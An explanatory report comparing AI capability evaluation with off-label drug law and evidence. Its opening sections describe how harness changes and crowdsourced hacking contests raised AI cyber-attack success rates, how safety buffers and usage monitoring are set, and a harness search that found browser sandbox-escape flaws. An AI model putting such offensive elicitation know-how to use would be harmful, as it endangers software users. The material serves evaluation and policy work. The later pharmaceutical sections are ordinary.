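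Hacking is an important exception, because researchers have measured it repeatedly and some early results were far too low. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives two examples. Meta's tests had reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two types of software attack, and a Google team raised these to 100% and 76% with fairly simple changes to the harness. On a different set of hacking puzzles, five weeks of work raised the reported success rate from 40% to 92%. A newer model probably accounts for part of that second rise, because the 92% came from GPT-4o, while the paper cited for the 40% dates from 2023, before GPT-4o existed.

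### Paying outsiders to look

Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, proposed that developers and governments offer outsiders prizes for getting the best performance they can from a model. To test the idea, they opened two hacking competitions to AI teams in March 2025. Each puzzle in such contests hides a piece of text that a team can reach only by breaking a code or exploiting a flaw.

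The first contest had 20 puzzles, 403 registered teams and $7,500 in prizes. Palisade had chosen the difficulty so that its own older harness would solve about half the puzzles. Four of the seven AI entries solved 19, far more than Palisade had expected, and the best of them finished in the top 5% of all teams.

It is less clear that the crowd was responsible for the result. One of the four entries came from a team that had spent about 500 hours on its harness, and another from a participant who had spent 17. A third, Palisade's own, was Anthropic's off-the-shelf Claude Code with a prompt about hacking contests. The puzzles were too easy to separate these entries, so the contest could not show how much the extra development time had helped.

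The second contest, a week later, was harder and did separate the teams. The team with the 500-hour harness solved 20 of 62 puzzles, while Palisade's Claude Code entry solved 5. About two-thirds of the puzzles required connecting to another machine, which Palisade had not built its harness to do. If Palisade had been the only tester, it would have reported a quarter of what an outside team achieved. This result supports crowdsourcing better than the first contest did, because a single tester is likely to miss the weaknesses of its own harness.

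But prizes will not attract everyone. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build hacking AI, and none accepted, though another start-up came forward uninvited and produced the 500-hour harness. Petrov and Volkov suspect that the nine had no need to prove themselves in public. A criminal group with a good harness would have even less reason to enter. Developers also can't learn from outsiders before a release without giving them access to the unreleased model, and it is hard to stop a large group from talking about it.

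### What a developer can know in advance

A developer can often anticipate the kinds of capabilities users might find in its model. OpenAI had tested an earlier model's ability to work out where a photo was taken, and Anthropic expected AI-run hacking well before it caught the espionage campaign. A developer can also look at how much harnesses have raised scores in the past and allow for similar gains by restricting the model, or adding protections, at a score somewhat below the one it considers dangerous. Davidson and colleagues call this a safety buffer.

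Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a dangerous task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated the warning level as reached once the model passed half the tasks. Even at a 10% success rate, someone who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

It is hard to decide how large the margin should be. In Donahue's collection, scores from the two harnesses differed by 20 points or more in 39% of the pairs. If a developer had always tested in the weaker harness, a 20-point margin would have covered the other 61%. Covering every pair would have required a 48-point margin. With that margin, a developer that considered a score of 60% dangerous would have to restrict any model that scored above 12%, including many that could never do serious harm.

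Davidson and colleagues point out that a developer needs a smaller safety margin if it can monitor how people use its model, because it can step in when someone finds a dangerous use. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this after release. Riegler and colleagues therefore want developers to do their most thorough elicitation before releasing weights, and independent testers to have the funding and access to try what the developer did not. Their paper mostly criticises relying on access restrictions, but they concede that the elicitation gap is the best argument for them.

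None of this would tell a developer exactly what users will find. AgentFlow also ran its harness search on an open-weight model, using 192 processors for a week, to look for flaws in a widely used web browser. The search found ten previously unknown flaws, and the browser's maker confirmed all of them. Two were critical because they let an attacker break out of the protected area where a browser runs web pages. The model's developer could have known that language models find security flaws and measured how good this one was at finding them, but it could not have listed the ten flaws without doing the search itself.

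A margin also needs a score to start from, and for locating photographs OpenAI had published none for o3.

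## How drug law divides responsibility for off-label prescribing

Drug makers, like AI developers, test a product for some uses and then sell it to people who find others. US law has had decades to work out who answers for those other uses, and the drug Vascepa illustrates the result. Vascepa is a purified form of fish oil and almost the entire business of its maker, Amarin. In 2012 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, approved it for people with dangerously high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. In 2019, after a trial with some 8,000 patients, the FDA approved a second use, reducing cardiovascular risk in high-risk patients who already take a statin. That use came to account for more than 75% of sales, according to Marquette University Law School's *The Skinny-Label Case*.

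Amarin, a drug company, has both defended and challenged the promotion of off-label uses. In 2015 it sued the FDA for the right to tell doctors about a use that was not on its drug's label. By 2026 it was before the Supreme Court, accusing a competitor of encouraging doctors to prescribe a cheaper copy of its drug for a use missing from the copy's label.

### Intended use

The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, and the maker may market it only for those. Doctors may prescribe it for other uses, because the states regulate the practice of medicine and federal law mostly doesn't restrict prescribing. In 2013, for example, a cardiologist could lawfully prescribe Vascepa off-label to a patient whose triglycerides were only moderately high. Off-label prescribing is ordinary in some fields. *Off-Label Inducement* (Simon 2026) gives the examples of cancer care and paediatrics, where doctors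 may have no approved drug to prescribe or the off-label use may be the accepted treatment.

A doctor may prescribe a drug for an unapproved use, but the company may not ask her to. This follows from the legal concept of "intended use". A drug's label must carry adequate directions for every use the maker intends, and the maker cannot add directions for an unapproved use without the FDA's permission. If the maker intends such a use, the label therefore lacks required directions and the drug is "misbranded". Selling it across state lines is then a crime, even though the pill and the label are exactly what the FDA approved.

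Liability therefore depends largely on how a prosecutor proves the company's intent. FDA regulation 21 CFR 201.128 refers to objective intent, which means what the company said and did rather than what its managers privately hoped. Advertisements, sales talk and the circumstances of distribution can be evidence.

Until 2021 the regulation also covered uses that a manufacturer knew about but did not offer its product for. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* quotes the version for medical devices, which required the manufacturer to supply adequate labelling for such uses. Amarin knew that doctors were prescribing Vascepa off-label. Taken literally, the rule would have required it to add directions for the off-label use, which it could not lawfully do, or stop selling the drug altogether.

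The FDA proposed deleting the sentence in 2015, issued a rule in 2017 that never took effect, and finally deleted it in a rule in force since September 2021. Washington Legal Foundation's *The FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions to Meet Market* (2022) quotes the current text, under which a company is not considered to intend an unapproved use "based solely on" its knowledge that doctors prescribe the product that way. This makes practical sense because companies learn about off-label use from their sales figures and from the injury reports they have to collect. If knowledge were enough to prove intent, the companies that monitored use most carefully would run the greatest legal risk.

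Sidley's *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations Affect Drug and Medical Device* (2021) points out that a company's knowledge of off-label use still counts as evidence when combined with other evidence, and objects that this leaves companies less certain of their legal position. Some companies had wanted the FDA to consider only promotional claims. The agency refused in the Federal Register (2021), citing four dissenting Supreme Court justices in an earlier tobacco case, who had observed that the statute uses the word "intended" and not "claimed". If a company knows that most of its sales are off-label and sends its sales staff to specialists who never treat the approved condition, a prosecutor could build a case on those two facts without a recording of anything the staff said.

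### What a maker may say

The First Amendment, which protects much commercial speech, has limited the ban on promotion. Alfred Caronia, a sales representative, promoted the narcolepsy drug Xyrem for unapproved uses. A jury convicted him of conspiring to misbrand it, and he was sentenced to a $25 fine, a year's probation and 100 hours of community service (Skadden, *Second Circuit Vacates Conviction Based on Off-Label Promotion*, 2012). In December 2012 a federal appeals court in New York threw out the conviction, holding that the government may not prosecute drug makers or their representatives for speech promoting a lawful off-label use of an approved drug (Brownlee, Taylor and Gould, *Second Circuit Vacates Misbranding Conviction for Pharmaceutical Representative on First Amendment Grounds*, 2012).

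The judges accepted that Caronia had promoted the drug off-label. Two of the three objected that the government, in trying him, had treated the promotion as the crime itself rather than as evidence of what the company intended. The third, Debra Ann Livingston, dissented, arguing that his words were valid evidence of intent.

The *Caronia* ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. It protects truthful speech about FDA-approved drugs, and Justia's *United States v. Caronia* (2012) notes that the court limited the ruling to drugs whose off-label use is not itself prohibited. The ruling binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Boston held that a jury in a misbranding case may consider what a company said about off-label uses, a possibility *Caronia* had left open.

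Amarin, the next company to benefit, wanted to tell doctors about research on an unapproved use for which they were already prescribing its drug Vascepa. The FDA largely conceded that the proposed statements were truthful, but threatened misbranding charges because their purpose would be to promote that use. A federal judge in New York sided with Amarin in 2015. Reed Smith's *Non-Patent Implications of Supreme Court's Skinny Label Hikma Decision* treats the disputed use as the same one the FDA approved four years later. If so, Amarin could tell doctors about the use for four years before it appeared on the label.

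Under the FDA's January 2025 guidance on scientific information about unapproved uses, a company may send doctors journal articles, clinical guidelines or its own summaries of studies, provided that the research is scientifically sound and the material is truthful and includes what a doctor needs to judge its weaknesses. The company should state plainly that the FDA has not approved the use, and should keep the material separate from its advertising. If it does all this, the FDA does not intend to treat the communication alone as evidence of a new intended use. The guidance does not bind the courts or the FDA itself, but a cautious company can follow it to reduce its legal risk.

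The government has recovered far more money under a different law, the False Claims Act. Public insurance programmes often do not cover off-label uses, so a company whose promotion leads doctors to bill the government for such a use may have caused a false claim. Simon cites settlements by Novartis, for more than $420 million in 2010, and Bayer, for $40 million, both of which began with whistleblower lawsuits. GSK reached a larger settlement in 2012, when it also pleaded guilty to misbranding two antidepressants and failing to report safety data on a diabetes drug.

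The effect of these cases on prescribing is doubtful. One study Simon cites found that the prosecution over Neurontin, an epilepsy drug, did not deter off-label prescriptions, though they fell after the settlement. Another found no reduction after investigations into the marketing of the antipsychotic olanzapine. The settlement money goes to governments and whistleblowers, so a patient who was hurt has to bring her own lawsuit.

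### Who pays for an injury

An injured patient can sue the doctor for malpractice, but must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful doctor would have done. Prescribing off-label is not in itself malpractice. But because the label gives no directions for the use, the doctor has to check the evidence for it herself.

Courts differ on how to treat the label as evidence in such a case. Simon reports that most let a jury see it if an expert also testifies about the standard of care. Defence lawyers writing on the Drug & Device Law Blog describe the majority view as the opposite, and say that Iowa's Supreme Court has joined the courts that exclude labels as evidence of the standard.

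The doctor also has to obtain informed consent, which in most states means disclosing any risk that would matter to a reasonable patient's decision. Most courts do not count a prescription's off-label status as such a risk. A doctor prescribing Vascepa in 2013 would have had to tell the patient about any serious bleeding risk she knew of, but could have left out that the FDA had never approved the drug for that kind of patient.

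Lawsuits that accuse a doctor of negligent off-label use are rare. Simon searched a large legal database and found fewer than 50.

The patient may also be able to sue the drug's maker, which has to warn of serious risks it knows about. These can include risks from uses it never sought approval for. The FDA can require a warning about an unapproved use if doctors commonly prescribe the drug for that use and it carries a significant hazard. But under the learned intermediary rule, the maker normally meets its duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor, because she knows the patient and chooses the drug, and so can turn a general warning into advice. If the maker gave her an adequate warning and she did not pass it on, the patient's claim is against her.

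Even when a drug maker's warning was inadequate, the patient has to show that a better one would have made a difference. In *Drake v. Allergan*, a doctor had given a child 12 units of Botox per kilogram of body weight. The child's family argued that Allergan, the manufacturer, had promoted doses above the recommended maximum. Allergan replied that no promotion had influenced the doctor, and that he would have given the same dose even if the company had told him that the safe maximum was 8 units. If a jury accepts such an argument, the patient loses the failure-to-warn claim.

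Injury claims arise under state law, so they can also fail because of pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. A patient's claim that a label should have carried another warning therefore depends on whether federal law let the maker add one. Makers of brand-name drugs can often add a warning before the FDA approves it, so the Supreme Court allowed a claim of this kind in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Makers of generic drugs have to keep their labels the same as the original's, so in 2011 and 2013 the Court blocked claims that would have required a generic maker to do something federal law forbade.

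Simon opens with a case that fell into this gap. The FDA had approved the heart drug Cordarone as a last resort for two kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, and its maker promoted it as a first treatment. A doctor prescribed it that way, and the patient died of complications. The lawsuit was against the manufacturer of the generic version, which had not promoted the drug that way, and the court held that federal law pre-empted the claim.

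Simon has argued elsewhere that courts apply pre-emption too readily in off-label cases. The Regulatory Review's *Off-Label Drug Use Liability* (2024) summarises his view that FDA approval of a drug for one use should not always shield the maker from liability when another use injures someone.

Patients can also sue for fraud, and such claims can survive pre-emption. But a fraud complaint usually has to identify who at the company made the false statement, what they said, and when and where they said it. A patient seldom knows what a sales representative told her surgeon, and she cannot make the company hand over its records until the case is under way. Less serious injuries rarely lead to a lawsuit at all. Someone who vomited for several weeks, for example, may have a good claim that no lawyer will find worth taking.

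### Off-label inducement

Simon's remedy is to hold the maker responsible for the doctor's negligence rather than for its own label. US law already makes a person liable for someone else's wrongful act if he knew it was wrongful and gave it substantial encouragement. Simon would apply this to drug makers and calls the result off-label inducement. An injured patient would have to prove six things:

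1. The maker promoted an off-label use that it would be negligent for a doctor to adopt.
2. The maker knew this or, in a broader version of the theory, should have known it.
3. The promotion encouraged doctors to use the drug that way.
4. The promotion caused this doctor to do so.
5. The doctor was negligent in doing so.
6. The patient suffered an injury as a result.

Simon argues that this claim avoids pre-emption because it does not depend on what the label should have said. He also thinks it avoids the First Amendment problem, because the law can penalise speech that encourages wrongful conduct even when the speech is true. Warning the doctor would not be a defence either, because a company that promotes a use no careful doctor would choose is still promoting malpractice, even if it lists the dangers.

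Much off-label promotion would remain lawful, as the Vascepa case shows, because the test is whether the use was negligent, not whether the FDA had approved it. Amarin's 2015 message to doctors concerned a use that they had widely adopted, and the FDA largely accepted that the message was truthful. A patient would have struggled to show that every careful doctor would have refused to prescribe the drug for that use.

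No court has ruled on the theory. Simon supports it with cases from copyright and patent law, where judges stretched the idea of inducement to deal with wrongdoers too numerous to sue. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that companies distributing file-sharing software could be liable for their users' copyright infringement because they had encouraged it, one of them by advertising its program as a replacement for Napster. Selling a product that people could misuse did not by itself make a company liable, a rule the Court had used two decades earlier to protect the makers of video recorders.

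His patent example was a case in which an appeals court held a generic maker liable after it truthfully advertised its drug as equivalent to the original. Three months after his article appeared, the Supreme Court weakened that example in the dispute over Vascepa.

A generic drug maker can get approval for a drug's unpatented uses by leaving the patented ones off its label, which is then called a skinny label. Hikma left the patented heart use off the label of its copy of Vascepa. That use was therefore on-label for Vascepa but off-label for a chemically equivalent copy, and pharmacists in many states could dispense the copy for either use. Hikma called its product a "generic version of Vascepa" and quoted sales figures for the brand that included the patented use, although it also stated that the FDA had not approved its version for uses not on its label. Amarin sued, arguing that doctors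 could read these statements as an invitation to infringe its patent.

All nine justices rejected the argument in June 2026. According to Fed Circuit Blog (2026), Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that the question was whether Hikma had actively encouraged infringement, not whether a doctor could take its statements that way. Neither knowing that others will infringe nor leaving something unsaid is enough. But the Court accepted that encouragement can be implicit if it is clear and affirmative, so it did not go as far as Hikma wanted.

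Reed Smith, a law firm that defends drug makers, called Simon's theory "dead on arrival". The firm has a point about the broader version, which would make a company liable for malpractice it should have foreseen, whatever it intended. In a footnote, the justices also disapproved of the approach in the equivalence case that Simon relied on. He also can't easily fall back on copyright law, because Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Holds That To State A Claim For Inducing Patent Infringement* (2026) expects the ruling to matter there too.

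But the ruling does not defeat the narrower version. The justices were interpreting a federal patent statute that contains the word "actively", whereas Simon's claim would arise under state injury law. He had also written that his theory did not depend on the comparison with patents and copyright. And a company that sends representatives to surgeons to recommend a particular unapproved operation has taken an affirmative step by any standard. Patients alleged something similar about Infuse, a bone graft that the FDA had approved for the lower spine. They said its maker, Medtronic, promoted it for use higher up.

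A more serious weakness is that the patient has to prove the doctor negligent, which is hardest when the company behaved worst by hiding studies that showed harm. A doctor who relied on the available evidence may have acted reasonably, in which case the company did not induce malpractice. Simon would address this by requiring doctors who hear about an off-label use from a sales representative to request the underlying studies. A doctor who did not would be negligent. If the company lied in response to the request, the patient could sue it for fraud, with the doctor as a willing witness.

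That might work, but it demands a lot of a busy doctor, and courts would first have to accept the new duty. Promotion can also change the standard of care. If a company persuades enough doctors, the use becomes customary and is much harder to call negligent. If both the doctor and the company are sued, both have good reason to tell the jury that the use is customary, whereas in an ordinary suit against the company alone, the doctor can testify freely about what its representatives told her. Simon acknowledges the problem and suggests settling with the doctor early.

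Simon also proposes that state legislatures make doctors strictly liable for certain off-label uses of new drugs, so that patients would not have to prove negligence. There would be exceptions for fields such as paediatrics that depend on off-label prescribing. He concedes that this could frighten doctors away from useful treatments, and that legislatures have a poor record of judging medical evidence; several have voted on COVID-19 treatments for reasons that had little to do with the evidence.

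### How knowledge returns to the label

Reporting is the main way to find out what a drug does, and it is faster than lawsuits. When a maker learns of a serious reaction that its label does not mention, it has to tell the FDA within 15 days, whether the doctor prescribed the drug on-label or off. Doctors and patients can report directly to the FDA but usually do not have to. The reports are useful for finding rare and striking injuries, but they don't reliably show how common an injury is, because many injuries go unreported and nobody counts how many people took the drug for that purpose without harm.

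Since 2007, the FDA has been able to order a company to study a serious risk that the reports suggest after approval, and to add a new safety warning to the label. A brand-name maker can also add a warning on its own initiative, as in *Wyeth*. News of harm from an off-label use can therefore reach the label fairly directly, and the maker bears most of the cost.

News that an off-label use works has no such route, because the FDA has no general power to make a company test whether a popular off-label use is effective. A company will usually run the trial and apply for approval only if it expects to profit. Amarin's patent on the heart use justified a trial with thousands of patients. Once generic versions are on sale, the company that pays for a trial has to share the extra sales with competitors that paid nothing. Simon hopes that liability for inducement would push companies to seek approval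 for uses they now promote without approval, but he expects this to affect mainly new drugs still under patent, since hardly anyone promotes the old ones.

Children are the main exception. Companies long had little reason to test drugs on them, because the adult market was larger and doctors prescribed to children anyway. Congress therefore generally requires a company seeking approval for a new drug or a new use to study it in children as well, unless the FDA grants a waiver. If the FDA also asks in writing for particular studies and the company carries them out, the company gets six more months of protection from generic competition, even if the drug turns out not to work in children. The label then has to report that result.

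For a drug that sells $1 billion a year, six months of protection covers about $500 million in sales, which can be many times the cost of the studies. But the reward depends on how well the drug sells to adults, not on how badly children need the information, and it is worth nothing for an old drug that already has generic competitors.

### State-supervised prescribing in France

In France, the medicines agency, ANSM, can temporarily authorise an off-label use if patients need it and no suitable approved drug exists, even if the drug's maker will not apply for approval of that use. A 2011 law gave the agency this power after a scandal over Mediator, a diabetes drug that French doctors had widely prescribed for weight loss until it was withdrawn in 2009. Since 2021 the arrangement has been called a compassionate prescribing framework.

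The agency can start the process without an application from the company. It reviews the available evidence and publishes a protocol specifying which patients may receive the drug, at what dose and with what monitoring. It can also require doctors to record what happens to those patients. The doctor must tell the patient that the prescription falls outside the drug's approval, which most US courts do not require.

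Baclofen, an old muscle relaxant, went from off-label use to approval as a treatment for alcohol dependence in France. Doctors there began prescribing it for this purpose, often at very high doses, after a cardiologist published an account of treating himself with it. ANSM, the French medicines agency, authorised the use under a protocol in 2014. In 2017, after a study of health insurance records linked high doses to more hospital admissions and deaths, ANSM cut the maximum to 80 milligrams a day. In 2018 it approved a version of the drug for alcohol dependence, with the same limit on the label.

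## What off-label prescribing has done for patients and to them

Few off-label uses get the official attention that baclofen got in France. Usually some doctors start prescribing a drug for a new purpose and others copy them. It can take decades to find out whether patients are better off, if anyone finds out at all.

### How common it is, and on what evidence

The most cited figures come from *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006), which used a 2001 survey of US doctors covering 160 common drugs. About 21% of prescriptions, or 150 million a year, were off-label, and 73% of those had little or no scientific support. Poorly supported off-label use therefore made up about 15% of all prescriptions for these drugs.

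Dartmouth Medical School's *Doctors Widely Prescribe Drugs For Uses Not Approved by the FDA* (2006) reports that researchers counted a use as supported if a standard drug reference listed at least good evidence that the drug worked for it. A use could fail this test because studies had gone badly or because nobody had done any, and those are very different situations for a patient. Of the prescriptions for gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, 83% were off-label, many of them for bipolar disorder or chronic pain. Among psychiatric drugs, 96% of off-label use had little or no support.

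Newer estimates depend heavily on how researchers define off-label. In *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025) analysed 1.6 million US prescriptions from 2016 to 2021. They found that 25% were off-label if approved use requires only that the patient has some condition for which the FDA approved the drug, and 44% if that condition must also be the reason for the prescription. Someone with epilepsy who takes gabapentin for back pain is on-label under the first definition and off-label under the second. The estimates they list from earlier studies range from 11% in Quebec to 38% in the United States.

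Off-label uses with weak evidence can be standard practice, so a doctor who follows clinical guidelines may still be prescribing on evidence the FDA would not accept. Kateel, Hegde and Holla (2025), in *Mapping the therapeutic versatility of WHO essential medicines*, looked up 486 drugs on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines and found that 60% had at least one documented off-label use. Only 11% of the off-label uses had the best grade of evidence, yet 64% appeared in clinical guidelines. *Recommendations on Off-Label Drug Use in Pediatric Guidelines* counted 605 recommendations about off-label use in guidelines for treating children. The guideline writers had formally graded the evidence for fewer than a quarter of them, and only one received the top grade.

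### Side effects in Quebec

*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2016) provides the best evidence on harm in adults. The study followed 46,021 patients at primary care clinics in Quebec who started 151,305 prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. The clinics used an electronic record in which doctors could enter the reason for each prescription and what happened afterwards. Most medical records don't link a drug to the reason for it, which is largely why nobody had done such a study in adults before.

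HMP Global Learning Network reported that about 12% of the prescriptions were off-label and that 81% of those lacked strong evidence. The researchers counted 3,484 adverse drug events (injuries or unwanted effects from a drug). They compared how often these occurred per month of treatment, adjusting for differences between the groups, such as how many drugs each patient took.

| Type of use | Adverse events per 10,000 months of treatment | Adjusted rate compared with on-label use | 95% confidence interval |
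|---|---|---|---|
| On-label | 12.5 | – | – |
| All off-label | 19.7 | 44% higher | 30% to 60% higher |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 54% higher | 37% to 72% higher |
| Off-label with strong evidence | not given | 10% higher | 12% lower to 38% higher |

The starting rate was low, so the 44% increase amounts to 5.5 extra events per 10,000 months of treatment, or about one every 150 years. Across the 150 million off-label prescriptions that American doctors write for common drugs, that would still affect a great many people.

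This was an observational study in which doctors chose who got which drug. It can show that off-label patients had more adverse events, but not that off-label prescribing caused them. Doctors often prescribe off-label after approved drugs have failed, and patients for whom several drugs have failed may be more prone to side effects from the next one. The researchers could adjust only for what was in the records.

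There are still two reasons to take the result seriously. Blankart and Lichtenberg note that sicker patients in Quebec were less likely to get off-label drugs, so poor health alone is an unlikely explanation. And if off-label patients were simply more fragile, those whose treatment had strong evidence behind it should also have had more adverse events than on-label patients, but their rate was not clearly higher. This does not show that well-supported off-label use is as safe as on-label use, because the group was small and the data are compatible with an increase of more than a third. Eguale and colleagues nevertheless describe the risk as the same.

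Observational data have misled doctors before. The FDA approved hormone replacement therapy for the symptoms of menopause, but doctors also prescribed it to prevent heart disease because observational studies suggested that it would. Researchers later ran a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug, and found that the therapy increased both heart disease and breast cancer (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025, *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*).

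The Quebec study also counted only harms. A drug with more side effects may still be worth taking if it works, and a patient can't learn from these figures whether it will.

If patients do better when evidence supports an off-label use, getting doctors to check the evidence should help, but there is little data on whether it does. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* includes a before-and-after comparison from the obstetrics department of one Chinese hospital. The share of off-label inpatient use without sufficient evidence fell from 30% in early 2021 to 9% a year later, after the new law passed. This is limited evidence because it covers one department over one year, and it doesn't show how the patients fared.

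### Children

Children depend on off-label prescribing more than most patients, and the studies of harm to them disagree. *Adverse drug reactions and off-label and unlicensed medicines in children* covered 1,388 patients in a children's hospital. Off-label or unlicensed medicines had 2.25 times the odds of being implicated in an adverse reaction. The rate was highest, at 19% of courses, for drugs approved for children but given to a child below the minimum age or weight, so at least for these drugs, the limits on the label were useful safety information.

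*Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders* found no such link among 230 patients at an Italian hospital. About 13% of prescriptions led to a reaction, whether or not they were off-label. The odds of a reaction were much higher for children taking two or three off-label drugs at once, but very few children did, and the estimates are extremely rough.

Some of that increase may only reflect the number of drugs. In the larger hospital study, each additional off-label or unlicensed medicine raised the rate of adverse reactions by about 30%, compared with about 20% for each additional authorised medicine, and very sick children get more of both. The same difficulty affects *Serious Adverse Drug Reactions Associated with Off-Label and Unlicensed Drug Use* (Joksimovic, Spasic and colleagues, 2026), which covers 14 years of Serbian reports. Reports involving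 off-label and unlicensed drugs were more often serious, and newborns had the highest odds of a serious report, but newborns in hospital are already fragile and hardly any drugs are approved for them.

Without off-label drugs, many of these children would have had no treatment. Such drugs are widely believed to have contributed to cure rates above 70% in childhood cancer, according to *A personalized molecular approach in multiple myeloma*. Nobody can measure that contribution, but it is hard to see how oncologists could have reached those rates by waiting for companies to seek approval in children.

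### Uses that doctors discovered

Doctors themselves discover a large share of the new uses for drugs. The medical literature described 143 new uses for 29 new drugs in the five years after the FDA approved them in 1998. Practising clinicians had discovered 82 of these uses, or 57%, without the involvement of drug company or university researchers. The count relies partly on asking the people who first published each use whether the idea was theirs, so it may slightly overstate the clinicians' share. The 143 uses are also only ideas, and some presumably don't work.

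Doctors in practice are well placed to think of new uses for a drug, but they have trouble testing them. *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing* explains that one prescriber rarely has enough cases to tell a real effect from a placebo effect, or from patients getting better on their own.

*Outcomes of off-label drug uses in hospitals* followed 226 patients at five Spanish hospitals. Most were getting an off-label drug because earlier treatments had not worked well enough. About 31% had a complete response and another 36% a partial one, while 5% had severe side effects. These results look very good for patients who had already had a median of three treatments, but they are hard to interpret because there was no comparison group, the treating doctors supplied some of the information, and the conditions varied so widely that an average over them means little.

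Bevacizumab is a case where researchers properly tested an idea that came from clinicians. Eye doctors began injecting tiny amounts of this cancer drug to treat a form of macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. The company behind it also sold ranibizumab, a closely related drug approved for the eye, at many times the price per dose, so it had little reason to pay for a trial that might show the cheaper drug to be just as good. The US government instead funded a trial called CATT, and in 2011 the researchers reported that the two drugs preserved sight about equally well.

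### Borrowed cancer drugs

Cancer doctors often prescribe drugs off-label, but usually within treatment guidelines. Among 165,912 US patients in *Systematic analysis of off-label and off-guideline cancer therapy usage* (2024), 18.6% had received at least one off-label drug, but only 4.4% had received one outside the guidelines. Patients who were in worse condition or had already tried other treatments were more likely to receive either kind.

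One popular form of off-label prescribing is to sequence a tumour's DNA, find a mutation that an existing drug targets, and give the drug even though the FDA approved it for a cancer in a different organ. *Genomic Therapy Matching in Rare and Refractory Cancers* (Lin, Thavaneswaran and colleagues, 2026) examines this approach in an Australian programme that profiled 3,383 patients with advanced cancer. It sorts treatments by the evidence for the match between drug, mutation and cancer type. Patients whose match had support from prospective trials lived a median of 21.2 months, against 12.8 months for patients on unmatched drugs.

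Patients given a drug that had worked against their mutation only in another cancer did no better than patients given unmatched drugs. Lin and colleagues report medians of 13.6 and 12.5 months, respectively. After adjustment, the first group's death rate was 40% higher, a difference barely distinguishable from chance. This study was also observational. Only 116 patients received well-supported matches, and that group could include patients whose drug was already approved for their own cancer, so the study gives no separate result for well-supported off-label use. Its findings add to the doubts the Quebec study raised about off-label use without strong evidence.

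Dutch researchers have tried to give patients the benefit of off-label treatment while also recording the results. *Prospective evaluation of genomics-guided off-label treatment*, by Verkerk, Spiekman and colleagues, describes a trial in which 1,610 cancer patients who had run out of standard options received one of 37 off-label drugs between 2016 and 2024. Of the patients who could be assessed, about 35% benefited, meaning that their tumours shrank or stayed stable for at least 16 weeks. Severe side effects from treatment occurred in 28%, and median survival was 8.2 months.

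Those are modest results, and because the trial had no control group, some of the "stable" tumours may have been slow-growing anyway. Results varied widely between patients, though. ecancer's *Large DRUP-trial sheds light on hidden potential of existing cancer drugs* (2026) mentions 67 exceptional patients whose cancer disappeared or did not progress for at least two years. In one group, whose tumours shared a particular type of genetic instability, the treatment worked well enough that the Netherlands now fully reimburses it.

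If the same 1,610 people had received the same drugs from their own oncologists, roughly as many would have benefited and as many would have suffered, but hardly anyone else would have learned from it. Verkerk and colleagues conclude that doctors should use these drugs off-label only where somebody systematically tracks the results. Specialists interviewed for *Navigating regulatory scenarios for accelerating drug repurposing in rare diseases* complained about the same lack of tracking in off-label use generally. But under the Dutch recommendation, a patient far from a participating hospital might go without the drugs.

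### Deaths that no single doctor could see

Heart-rhythm drugs are the classic case of a treatment that seemed sensible but killed people. After a heart attack, the damaged heart often produces extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains why a drug that suppresses these beats was expected to prevent sudden death. The beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping.

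The FDA approved flecainide in 1984 for sustained ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, according to *Flecainide How and When*. Doctors also gave it to many heart attack survivors who had only scattered extra heartbeats, a much milder problem.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested whether flecainide and a similar drug, encainide, helped people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. Researchers gave about half of the 1,498 participants one of the drugs and the other half a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo. Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were 3.6 times as frequent.

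It may seem incredible that doctors could miss a drug that more than doubled the death rate. But heart attack survivors die fairly often anyway. Suppose that 3% of them would die within ten months untreated and 7.5% on the drug. A doctor who treats 20 such patients should expect 1.5 deaths instead of 0.6, and the chance that none of them dies is

0.925²⁰ ≈ 0.21

So one doctor in five would see no deaths. Most of the others would see one or two, in patients whose hearts were already damaged, and the heart monitor would show that the extra beats had gone. In a trial the size of CAST, the same rates would produce about 57 deaths on the drugs and 22 on placebo, a difference nobody could overlook. The full results appeared in 1991, seven years after flecainide's approval.

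It took a randomised trial, CAST, to find the deaths, but philosophers of medicine disagree about what the case shows. Jeremy Howick gives the standard account, that statistics from trials are a better guide than reasoning about mechanisms. Bennett Holman replies that drug company money had distorted the evidence so badly that the case isn't a fair test of that kind of reasoning.

Doctors then arguably applied CAST's findings too broadly. The review of flecainide in structural heart disease criticizes them for extending the warning from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions, whom CAST had not studied. Some of these people may since have gone without a drug that would have helped them.

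Doctors also prescribed antipsychotics off-label to calm agitated patients with dementia. It took an FDA review of placebo-controlled trials to establish that the drugs increased the risk of death. The agency warned doctors in 2005, more than a decade after the first of the newer antipsychotics reached the market. People with dementia are usually old and often ill, so a death rarely makes anyone suspect the medicine. Low-dose aspirin for healthy older people seemed even safer. Kadiyala and colleagues describe how doctors recommended it for years to prevent a first heart attack before a large trial found that it increased major bleeding with no net benefit.

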